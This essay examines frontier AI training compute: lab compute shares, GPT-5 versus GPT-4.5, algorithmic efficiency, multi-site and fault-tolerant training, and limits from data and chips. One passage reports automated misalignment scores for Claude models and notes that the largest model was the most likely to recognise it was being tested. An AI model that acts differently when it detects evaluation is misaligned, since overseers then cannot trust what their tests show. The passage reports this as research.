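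In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it allocates its computing in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of its R&D computing and AI-driven R&D used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic cautioned that the 6% does not measure its total effort on safety, because safety research usually needs less computation than frontier training, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Neither percentage separates final runs from experiments.

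The 12% reflects a growing demand for chips within research. Developers once used these chips only to train or test models, but now also use them to run the models that do the research. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

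A training run can use a small share of a developer's computing capacity for the year and still occupy a large share of its chips while it lasts. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. He told Transformer that tying up about half of the company's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible". Using half of a fixed fleet for three months takes up an eighth of its capacity over a year.

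### Why GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's projected spending on R&D computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

The main reason was that post-training had become a much better use of computation than pretraining. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then produced reasoning models, and tripling post-training computation became at least as useful as tripling the much larger amount used for pretraining. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods could cut the pretraining computation needed for a given performance by a factor of ten. In its illustration, a model that had needed $200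 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. This reduces the total from $202 million to $22 million, excluding the cost of the extra experiments.

On the capabilities index that Anthropic published, the reasoning models o1 and o3 score 142.5 and 149, against 127 for GPT-4o, which has almost the same pretraining loss. Both also score higher than GPT-4.5, which had a larger pretraining run. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, the reasoning training for o1 at its high setting probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o.

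Some of that improvement depends on extra computation at inference. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, greater use of computation at inference and models' written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. A developer that relies on these methods needs less computation for pretraining but more for each answer, which leaves fewer chips for the next training run.

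OpenAI could have reached GPT-4.5's total training compute by applying the new RL methods to GPT-4.5 or by training a smaller model for longer, so RL alone doesn't explain why GPT-5 used less. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and probably the data. Every RL trial takes longer on a larger model, and good tasks take time to design. OpenAI was also under pressure to release a model soon, because Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding and many people had expected GPT-5 since late 2023. It therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could before the release.

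### The forecast for GPT-6

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training could not keep delivering gains for so little extra compute. Suppose post-training starts at 1% of pretraining compute. Tripling it then adds about 2% to the whole run. If it grows tenfold every four months, one of the rates Epoch AI cites, it equals pretraining after eight months, and tripling it at that point doubles the run. From then on, further progress requires larger runs, whether the developer scales up pretraining or post-training.

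The forecast was right that training compute would rise above GPT-4.5's, since OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its largest run so far. Outside estimates also support this, though less firmly. Epoch AI judged that GPT-4.5 used slightly less compute than Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore be about twice GPT-4.5's total or a little more.

OpenAI also returned to pretraining, as Epoch AI had expected. Its pretraining loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

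Training compute has grown more slowly than Epoch AI expected. It predicted a return to the earlier trend, "though perhaps not for long". OpenAI's largest run doubled in the 19 months between GPT-4.5 and Astra, whereas at fivefold growth a year it would have grown about 13-fold. Josh You's more cautious prediction in Transformer, that no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would appear until 2027, has held up better, unless the higher guesses for Anthropic's Mythos are correct.

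Astra was also a small part of OpenAI's spending. Using 275,000 H100e for 100 days would cost $1.1 billion at $1.70 per H100e-hour, about what OpenAI appears to have paid in late 2025. That is 2% of the $50 billion the company planned to spend on computing in 2026.

### What algorithmic progress replaces

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in method that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. It includes better model designs, better training procedures and, in most definitions, better data. Researchers often combine it with the amount of computation in a single quantity, effective compute:

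effective compute = efficiency × training compute

If a capability takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with last year's methods, new methods that are three times as efficient can reach it with 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the same effective compute. Under the baseline used for the fleets above, the developer then needs 29,000 H100e for 100 days instead of 88,000. It can use the other 59,000 for something else, or keep them in the run and reach a capability that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old methods.

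Measuring the gain in efficiency requires a common scale for models from different years, but most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this by fitting many overlapping benchmarks to a single scale of model capability and benchmark difficulty. Efficiency has improved if a newer model reaches an older one's score with less computation.

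Efficiency gains also give developers a reason to wait. If training methods become three times as efficient in a year, a developer that delays a run by a year can get the same model with a third of the computation. Lorica writes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks another burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly from research done by AI. A developer that expects this has less reason to use its whole fleet for a run with today's methods.

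xAI's Grok 4 illustrates the risk of relying on size. It was the largest known run at the time, but observers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". One model is thin evidence, and outsiders don't know how good xAI's methods were.

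### Kaplan's argument for smaller runs

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued that algorithms have improved so quickly that they now account for most of the growth in capability, and that pretraining loss is a much better guide to a model's capability than the total compute used in a run. As research becomes more productive, he wrote, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research. 机器之心 reports that he also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all need so much of it.

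These two claims can both be true if developers use the large total to make the discoveries that keep each run small. Anthropic's spending fits this explanation. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Yet most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A run of that size would cost $70 million to $320 million, or roughly 1 to 3% of that quarter's spending, at the $1.03 to $4.50 per H100e-hour implied by its cloud bills and the new SpaceX contracts.

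However, a developer needs more than rapid progress to stay at the frontier with small runs. If every developer adopts the same threefold improvement, the one with the largest run is still ahead. A developer limited to 10²⁶ FLOP could match the effective compute of a run of Astra's size only if its methods were about nine times as efficient as its rival's. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports Sam McCandlish as saying that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledged that it cannot see their training data. An efficiency lead also disappears when methods leak or others rediscover them.

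Opus 5.5 would be a good test of Kaplan's scenario. It scored 177.4 on the capabilities index, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's 176.4, although Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. If Opus 5.5 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the scenario has already happened at least once. Nesov infers from the disclosure that both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top-scoring released model, probably took more. So far, the disclosure shows that small runs can sometimes advance the frontier, but not that they can keep a developer there.

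### Evidence that larger runs still pay

Several observers attributed the jump in capability with Mythos Preview in April 2026 to a larger pretraining run. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd lists this as one of several possible causes and points out that Mythos costs customers about five times as much as Opus, which suggests a model about five times as large, though price is a poor guide to size. A model five times the size of Opus, trained on five times the data, would take 25 times the computation. Starting from Nesov's revised figure for Opus, that gives 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, above even Greenblatt's guess of about 10²⁷.

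A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* reaches a similar figure from hardware. It starts from 300 megawatts, enough for about 200,000 H100s, and calculates that the chips would deliver 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months at 40% of their 8-bit speed. The total would be half that in 16-bit arithmetic. But 300 megawatts is about a fifth of the power Anthropic probably had at the end of 2025, and the comment assumes that Anthropic gave that much to one run. The calculation therefore shows only that Anthropic could have trained such a model.

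The published losses are better evidence that pretraining mattered, though they don't separate the effect of model size from that of training method. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, while their scores on the index rise from 130 to 140.5, so Anthropic's progress in that period came from work done after pretraining. The loss then fell to 0.250 with Mythos Preview and 0.237 with Fable 5.2, and an unreleased model from November 2026 has reached 0.225 and scores 186.3. Pretraining and capability improved together, as they did at OpenAI after GPT-5.2.

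It is less clear how much the better pretraining improved the models' capabilities. OpenAI's loss has fallen faster since early 2026, but its models' scores on the capabilities index have not accelerated equally, according to 机器之心's report on an analysis by the evaluator METR. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. If so, developers could keep improving their models for some time without larger pretraining runs.

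Kaplan himself offers a reason for larger pretraining that is unrelated to capability. Among four Claude models post-trained at about the same time, the larger ones behaved better in Anthropic's automated tests. The misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. He calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. Still, it is a reason not to cut pretraining compute and compensate with more RL.

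Efficiency gains also depend on large experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. The leading developers' total compute has recently grown faster than that, so they can run more such experiments each year, but a laboratory whose compute stayed constant would gradually lose the ability to develop such innovations.

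Some methods improve efficiency much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which activating only part of a model for each token improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵ FLOP. A researcher who tested this only at the smaller size might discard it. If the benefit kept growing beyond 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer that never trained above that size would miss the further gains.

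This dependence may help explain why final runs take such a small share of R&D computing. Suppose a reliable test of an idea takes 1% as much computation as the final run, and a laboratory tests 900 ideas. The tests then take nine times as much computation as the run, which is 10% of the total. If the laboratory triples its final run and the tests must grow in proportion, its total computing must triple too. Most of the capacity that appears to be spare would then be unavailable for a larger run, because taking chips from the experiments would make that run less efficient.

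Greenblatt's personal estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* is that algorithmic progress accounts for perhaps 60 to 80% of all AI progress, and that larger training runs and more spending on data account for the rest. The experiments behind algorithmic progress also use compute, so hardware contributes more than the remaining 20 to 40%.

### What unused headroom implies about returns

A developer that could make its training run ten times larger but chooses not to has judged that the extra chips are worth more elsewhere. GPT-5 is a clear case, because OpenAI could get more from RL and experiments than from another large pretraining run. A larger model might still have been better, since the returns to a larger run can be substantial and still be lower than the returns to other uses.

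As a developer's fleet grows, a training run of a given size takes a smaller share of its chips. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken about half of OpenAI's chips in early 2025. In late 2026, it would take about 6% of the 5.2 million H100e that OpenAI may have, for 100 days. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take more than half of that fleet. The need to keep chips for other work is therefore still a good explanation for why nobody has trained a model on that scale, but a much weaker one for why the largest known run is still below 10²⁷ FLOP.

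OpenAI probably chose Astra's size when its fleet was a third as large, which explains part of the difference. If fleets keep growing and developers still don't attempt runs of several times 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027, low returns will become a more likely explanation, though technical obstacles or deliberate restraint could also be the cause. 机器之心 reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Such a delay leaves capacity unused regardless of what a larger run would have achieved.

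## Whether a whole fleet could train one model

A company could probably train one model on most of its chips, but it would run short of pretraining text before it reached a hardware limit. Nesov estimates that the usable supply of text supports a pretraining run of about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is six or seven times GPT-6 Astra's total, and a third of what OpenAI's fleet could deliver in 100 days in late 2026. Distance between sites, chip failures and network speed are engineering problems with known remedies, but no developer has publicly shown that they work on a whole fleet.

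| Obstacle | Run size at which it starts to matter, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Supply of text for pretraining | 3 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Chip failures, without new training methods | 5 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁸ |
| Network speed within a site, with H100s | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Distance between sites, with dedicated fibre | above 5 × 10²⁸ |
| Network speed within a site, with GB200s | about 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Delays that extra hardware cannot remove | 2 × 10³¹ |

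Two other obstacles, incompatible chips and the limit on a run's length, reduce what a fleet of any size can contribute.

### Sharing a batch between distant sites

The simplest way to use several sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of every batch of text. From its part it computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to adjust that parameter to reduce the model's errors. The sites then exchange and average their gradients, make the same adjustment, and start the next batch with identical copies. If each number in the gradient takes 16 bits, the exchange between two sites takes roughly:

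exchange time = signal delay + (16 bits × parameters ÷ bandwidth)

Training a hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters across two sites would mean exchanging a gradient of 32 terabits (trillions of bits). GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts Microsoft's linked data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta 700 miles (1,130 kilometres) apart. A signal in optical fibre takes 5 microseconds per kilometre, or about 11 milliseconds to travel that distance and back. If a batch takes 5 seconds to process and the developer allows another 5% (250 milliseconds) for the exchange, 239 milliseconds remain to carry the gradient. The link would then need a bandwidth of 134 terabits per second in each direction.

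That is within reach of a large company. Microsoft said in 2025 that its network between AI sites supported up to 400 terabits per second, according to *Multicluster training*, a page of technical notes. If the two sites had all of that bandwidth, the exchange would take about 90 milliseconds, compared with 53 minutes over a business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP on 3.7 million NVIDIA chips. The chips would draw 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by a 4,800-kilometre fibre network. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, with 4 trillion active for each token, and would train on 2,000 trillion tokens. The compute figure assumes 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation. Under the 16-bit baseline used for the fleets above,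 the same chips would deliver about 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, nearly twice as much as OpenAI's fleet of late 2026.

Epoch AI assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run has 1.8 million batches, each taking about 4.8 seconds. With links of 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second between neighbouring sites, each exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, of which 24 are signal delay. Even if the chips did nothing else during the exchanges, this would add less than 5 days to a 100-day run. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

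The result depends heavily on the batch size. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, but beyond a critical size, adding more text hardly reduces the noise. Epoch AI extrapolated the batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from research suggesting that the critical size grows with the square root of the amount of training text. DeepSeek-V3 trained with at most 63 million tokens per batch. If that were the limit, the run would need 32 million batches, each taking 0.27 seconds to compute, and each exchange would take about 80% as long as the computation. The run could then last about 180 days instead of 105, unless the developer overlapped the exchanges with computing or built faster links.

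Faster links exist between Meta's data-centre regions. The company's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives capacities of 16 to 48 petabits per second between pairs of regions, several times what the imagined run needs. Switches are also getting faster. Epoch AI's cost estimate assumes switches that handle 51.2 terabits per second, and Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*, present a Meta switch that handles 102.4.

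Epoch AI nevertheless expects developers to prefer single campuses for as long as they can find enough power. Long links add points of failure, and laying fibre across state lines requires many permits. But this expectation is about new construction, and a company that wants to use the fleet it already owns would have to train across several campuses.

### Runs that already span several sites

Google trained its first Gemini models at several sites. It grouped its TPUs into superpods of 4,096 chips, kept at least one full copy of the model in each, and used data parallelism between them, according to *Multicluster training*. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* confirms that the largest of these models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, trained across multiple data centres. For Gemini 2.5, Google split the batches between neighbouring buildings. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) cites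 a SemiAnalysis ranking in which Google's two largest linked systems are groups of campuses around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio, which suggests that short distances are part of its plan.

OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster. NVIDIA has built multi-site training into its NeMo software and has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

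Microsoft has gone furthest in building data centres to train models together over long distances. Its Atlanta site, part of its Fairwater family of data centres, began operating in October 2025. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated fibre network that connects Atlanta to the Wisconsin site and to older AI supercomputers. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job", and the company says it separated the sites because land and power are scarce. Neither announcement names a model trained this way. Microsoft finished the first Wisconsin data centre only in June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026), so there has been little time for a large joint training run.

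These examples suggest that training one model across two or three large sites is realistic today. Using a whole fleet would be harder, because it includes many smaller sites built to serve customers, which may not have such fast links.

### Exchanging updates less often

Developers can reduce the need for bandwidth by synchronising the sites less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its copy of the model for a set number of batches and then shares only the total change in its parameters. The system averages these changes and sends the result back to every site. A later version divides the model into fragments and exchanges one fragment at a time, which avoids peaks in traffic.

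*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) also removed the need for sites to wait for each other. A central program collects fragments of the model from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more text, and continues without any site that has failed. In the paper's experiments, the model was split into 24 fragments, and sites sent one after each batch. In the two-site example above, this would mean sending 1.3 terabits every 5 seconds, or about 270 gigabits per second, which is one five-hundredth of the bandwidth that ordinary data parallelism needed.

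The method has worked on small models. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In a more controlled comparison, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks with eight separate groups of chips, against 70.1% with ordinary training.

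That controlled run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, a thirty-thousandth of Astra's total. Douillard and colleagues found that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, but their largest models were far smaller than those at the frontier. A developer would take a considerable risk by committing its whole fleet to the method on this evidence. Ordinary data parallelism is still the safer choice for sites with dedicated fibre.

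### Splitting the work within a site

When sites use data parallelism between them, each site must still divide its share of the work among hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers combine several methods to do this. They give groups of chips different text, split single matrix multiplications between chips, assign successive layers of the model to different chips, and, in models that use only some parameters for each token, put the alternative parts on separate chips.

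Each division leaves a chip with smaller matrices to multiply, which it does less efficiently. An H100 can perform about 300 8-bit multiply-add operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory. It therefore spends more time fetching data than calculating when it multiplies square matrices with fewer than about 900 numbers on a side. The network between chips imposes a similar minimum on matrix size. Larger batches would keep the matrices large, but batches can usefully grow only up to the critical batch size.

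In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) simulated these effects for three-month runs. With H100s, utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once training compute reached about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for models that use all their parameters for each token, and 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for models that use only some. OpenAI's fleet of late 2026 would just about reach the lower threshold in 100 days.

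Beyond the threshold, each extra chip adds less computation. In the theory, utilisation falls roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips would still deliver about five times the computation.

Latency, the minimum time each step takes however many chips share the work, sets a harder limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put it at 9 microseconds for one matrix multiplication and the communication that goes with it. A model with 100 layers needs 400 of these in sequence for each batch, which takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so at most 2.2 billion batches fit into three months. At 4 million tokens per batch, the model would train on 8.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. By the 6ND formula, this run would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. All the AI chips running in the world in late 2026 would deliver less than a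 hundredth of that in 100 days.

The simulations stop at the H100, and newer hardware has raised the lower threshold. NVIDIA connected H100s at full speed only in groups of eight, whereas a GB200 rack connects 72 chips. If the paper's formula treats such a rack as a single large processor, with 400 gigabits per second of outside bandwidth for each chip, the threshold rises about tenfold, to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is slightly more than all the world's chips could deliver in 100 days. The Fairwater sites have 800 gigabits per second for each chip, which would raise the threshold beyond 10³⁰ FLOP. These figures are rough, because the threshold varies with the fourth power of the network's bandwidth. Newer chips can also lower the threshold. The H100 had a lower one than the older A100 (2 × 10²⁸ against 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP), because its arithmetic had sped up more than its network.

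Larger batches would also raise the threshold, which grows with the square of the batch size. DeepSeek-V3's batches of 63 million tokens are almost 16 times the 4 million used in the calculation. The gain for DeepSeek-V3 is less than the square of that ratio, because the model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, and the formula gives such models a lower threshold at a fixed batch size. Even so, data movement within a site seems unlikely to stop any company from using its present fleet.

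### Failures

In synchronised training, one failed chip can stop all the others. While training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s in 2024, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours. It still kept training running more than 90% of the time by saving the model's state regularly and automating most restarts. That rate averages one interruption per chip every 5.8 years. A fleet of 2.5 million chips with the same reliability would be interrupted about every 70 seconds.

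At that rate a developer cannot restart the whole run after each failure. Google's newer practice is "elastic" training, in which the run drops the group of chips that contains the failure and continues with the rest after a short reconfiguration. Decoupled DiLoCo confines even the reconfiguration to one group of chips. Douillard and colleagues simulated how much of a cluster's time would go to useful work if each chip failed once a year on average:

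| Number of chips | Restart after each failure | Elastic training | Decoupled, 8 groups | Decoupled, 16 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 300,000 | 57% | 80% | 96% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

Google DeepMind's announcement compares 88% for the new method with 27% for conventional training. The 27% is for runs without elasticity, so the fairer comparison is with 58%.

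One failure per chip per year is also a pessimistic assumption, almost six times the rate Meta recorded. At Meta's rate, 2.4 million chips would fail about as often as 410,000 do in the simulation, and roughly three-quarters of the time would be useful with elastic training alone. Newer hardware could do worse, because a fault in a GB200 rack may disable many of its 72 chips.

If a developer accepts losing 30% of its time, elastic training can use up to about 600,000 chips on the harsh assumption, or 3.5 million at Meta's rate. With GB200s running for 100 days, the training runs would total about 5 × 10²⁷ and 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP respectively, before subtracting the lost time.

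Companies can also keep spare chips to replace those that fail. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the Ohio cluster behind Meta's recent Muse models. More than 11% of the cluster's AI chips have either failed or are idle spares, according to *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian news report that attributes the figure to Meta. Holding back a similar share of a whole fleet would reduce the compute available for training by only 0.05 orders of magnitude.

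### Chips of different makes

Fleets contain chips that do not easily work together. NVIDIA's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium each have their own programming tools, networks and communication software. They also differ in speed, memory and how they round numbers. In synchronised training, faster chips have to wait for the slowest, so a developer has to divide the work so that every type finishes its share at the same time. Splitting one matrix multiplication between chips from different makers would be especially hard, because they would have to exchange results several times in every layer.

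An easier approach is to give each type of chip a complete copy of the model, so only gradients or parameter changes pass between types. Douillard and colleagues tried this with two types of TPU whose speeds differed by 18%, and artificially added a further 10% variation. When every group had to wait for the slowest, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When no group waited, they did so 100% of the time, but the average score on image benchmarks fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. A short waiting period, long enough for most groups to send their updates, raised the score to 37.0% and kept the chips fully busy.

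The model in that test had only 2 billion parameters, and Google had made all the chips. Training one model on both TPUs and NVIDIA chips would also require two versions of the training program that behave almost identically over months, because small differences in arithmetic can accumulate.

A company can avoid the problem by using only its most common type of chip. Google would then keep about three-quarters of its December 2025 fleet, a loss of 0.1 orders of magnitude. Anthropic, which got about half its capacity from Trainium2, would lose 0.3. OpenAI would lose the least, because it rents mostly NVIDIA chips, though of several generations.

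### How long a run is worth continuing

The nine-month limit on a run's length follows from two rates of progress. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. Together they make each dollar 4.05 times as productive every year. Suppose a developer has to finish by a fixed date and starts L years before it. Its effective compute is then proportional to:

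L × 4.05⁻ᴸ

The first factor grows with the length of the run, and the second shrinks because a longer run must start earlier, with older technology. The product is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln 4.05 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's central estimate, which has a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, which is the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would fall below six months.

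Most of the benefit of a long training run comes early. A 100-day run achieves 71% of the effective compute of an 8.6-month run that finishes on the same day, although the longer run uses 2.6 times as much FLOP. The FLOP count of the 180-day runs in the headroom calculations above therefore overstates their value.

The argument's assumption that a run's technology is fixed at the start is too strict. Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips during a run, and they can probably adopt some new methods too. Both would make longer runs more worthwhile.

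Epoch AI's central estimate for when training runs will reach the 8.6-month limit, May 2027, now looks early. Training Astra would have taken about 109 days on 100,000 chips using 16-bit arithmetic. If run lengths grow from there by a factor of 1.4 a year, the rate Epoch AI found for leading language models since 2020, they will not reach the limit until spring 2029.

### The supply of text

Pretraining needs more text as models grow. If a developer uses r tokens for each active parameter, a supply of D tokens supports a model with D ÷ r parameters, and the 6ND formula becomes:

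C = 6 × D² ÷ r

At the end of 2024, Nesov considered 50 trillion tokens a plausible amount of useful text and assumed that a developer could repeat it five times with little loss, which gives 250 trillion tokens. At 60 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 4.2 trillion active parameters, using 6 × (2.5 × 10¹⁴)² ÷ 60 ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Repeating the text fifteen times would bring less benefit per token but raise the limit to about 5.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

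All three inputs are uncertain. The largest datasets of known size at the time held 15 to 18 trillion tokens, so the 50 trillion includes a lot of text that developers had been leaving out. The experiments on repetition used at most about 10²² FLOP, several hundred thousand times less than the run in question. Nesov once assumed 120 tokens per parameter for Anthropic's Opus models, which would halve the limit to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while the 20 that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use would instead triple it to 1.9 × 10²⁸.

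The limit is also soft, because a developer can train a larger model on the same text and accept a smaller improvement for each extra FLOP. Using OpenAI's whole late-2026 fleet for 100 days to train on 250 trillion tokens would produce a model with about 12 trillion active parameters, or 21 tokens per parameter. Such a run is feasible, but every answer from the model would take nearly three times as much arithmetic as one from the 4.2-trillion-parameter model.

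Epoch AI's imagined 23-site run would use 2,000 trillion tokens. That is 40 times Nesov's figure for the supply of text, so the model would have to train on each text 40 times. Epoch AI intended the run as a test of networks and did not claim that pretraining on this scale would be sensible.

Synthetic data can enlarge the supply with little compute. A model with 450 billion active parameters, Nesov's revised guess for Opus, could generate 50 trillion tokens using 2 × 4.5 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹³ = 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 5% of Astra's total. If this text were as useful as the original 50 trillion tokens, doubling the supply would quadruple the limit to 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than OpenAI's fleet could deliver in 100 days. Generated text is unlikely to contain as much new information, so the real gain would be smaller. Video and scanned documents are other possible sources.

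### Reinforcement learning on many sites

In RL, the model learns from text it generates, and a developer can use one task for many attempts, so the stock of existing text does not directly limit the computation. A run that used most of its FLOP for RL could far exceed 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP without more pretraining data if the developer had enough good tasks.

RL also suits a scattered fleet because different sites can generate attempts, which is inference, without exchanging gradients. A billion tokens of attempts take up a few gigabytes, whereas one full gradient for the 2-trillion-parameter model takes up 4 terabytes. The sites need updated parameters from time to time, which also take up 4 terabytes, but they can keep working with a slightly old version while the new one arrives. A link of 1 terabit per second would deliver it in 32 seconds.

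How much of RL a developer can spread out this way depends on how many of the attempts the model learns from. Generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as learning from it, so generation is a quarter of the total arithmetic if the model learns from every attempt, and 77% if it learns from one in ten. If generation ran at a quarter of the utilisation achieved in learning, it would take 57% of the chip time even if the model learned from every attempt.

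Epoch AI expects that much of the computation in a 10-gigawatt cluster would go to generating RL attempts and synthetic data, which needs far less coordination than the pure pretraining run in its study. A company could therefore keep pretraining and the learning part of RL at its best-connected sites and use the rest of its fleet to generate attempts and text. Not every site would need fast links, and chips of different makes would be easier to use because they would return text instead of gradients.

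## How fast capacity is growing, and what limits it

Once a training run uses most of a company's chips, later runs can grow only as fast as the company adds chips. The world's stock of AI chips, measured in H100 equivalents, roughly tripled in 2025 and grew about 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. Chip production is probably the tightest limit on that growth today, but by 2030 the limit is more likely to be money.

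### The stock and the yearly additions

The stock of computing capacity is all the chips sold so far, while additions are the chips sold in a given quarter or year. Epoch AI estimates that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It presents this as growth in the stock, but it fitted the trend to quarterly sales, so the figure describes additions. More recently, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

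Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates shows both rates side by side:

| Year | Additions, in millions of H100e | Stock at year end | Growth of additions | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 | | |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 4.1-fold | 4.4-fold |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20.2 | 2.5-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 2026, if additions grow 2.5-fold | 33 | 53 | 2.5-fold | 2.6-fold |

The growth shown for 2024 is too high, because the data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in that year. For NVIDIA and Google alone, the stock grew about 3.6-fold.

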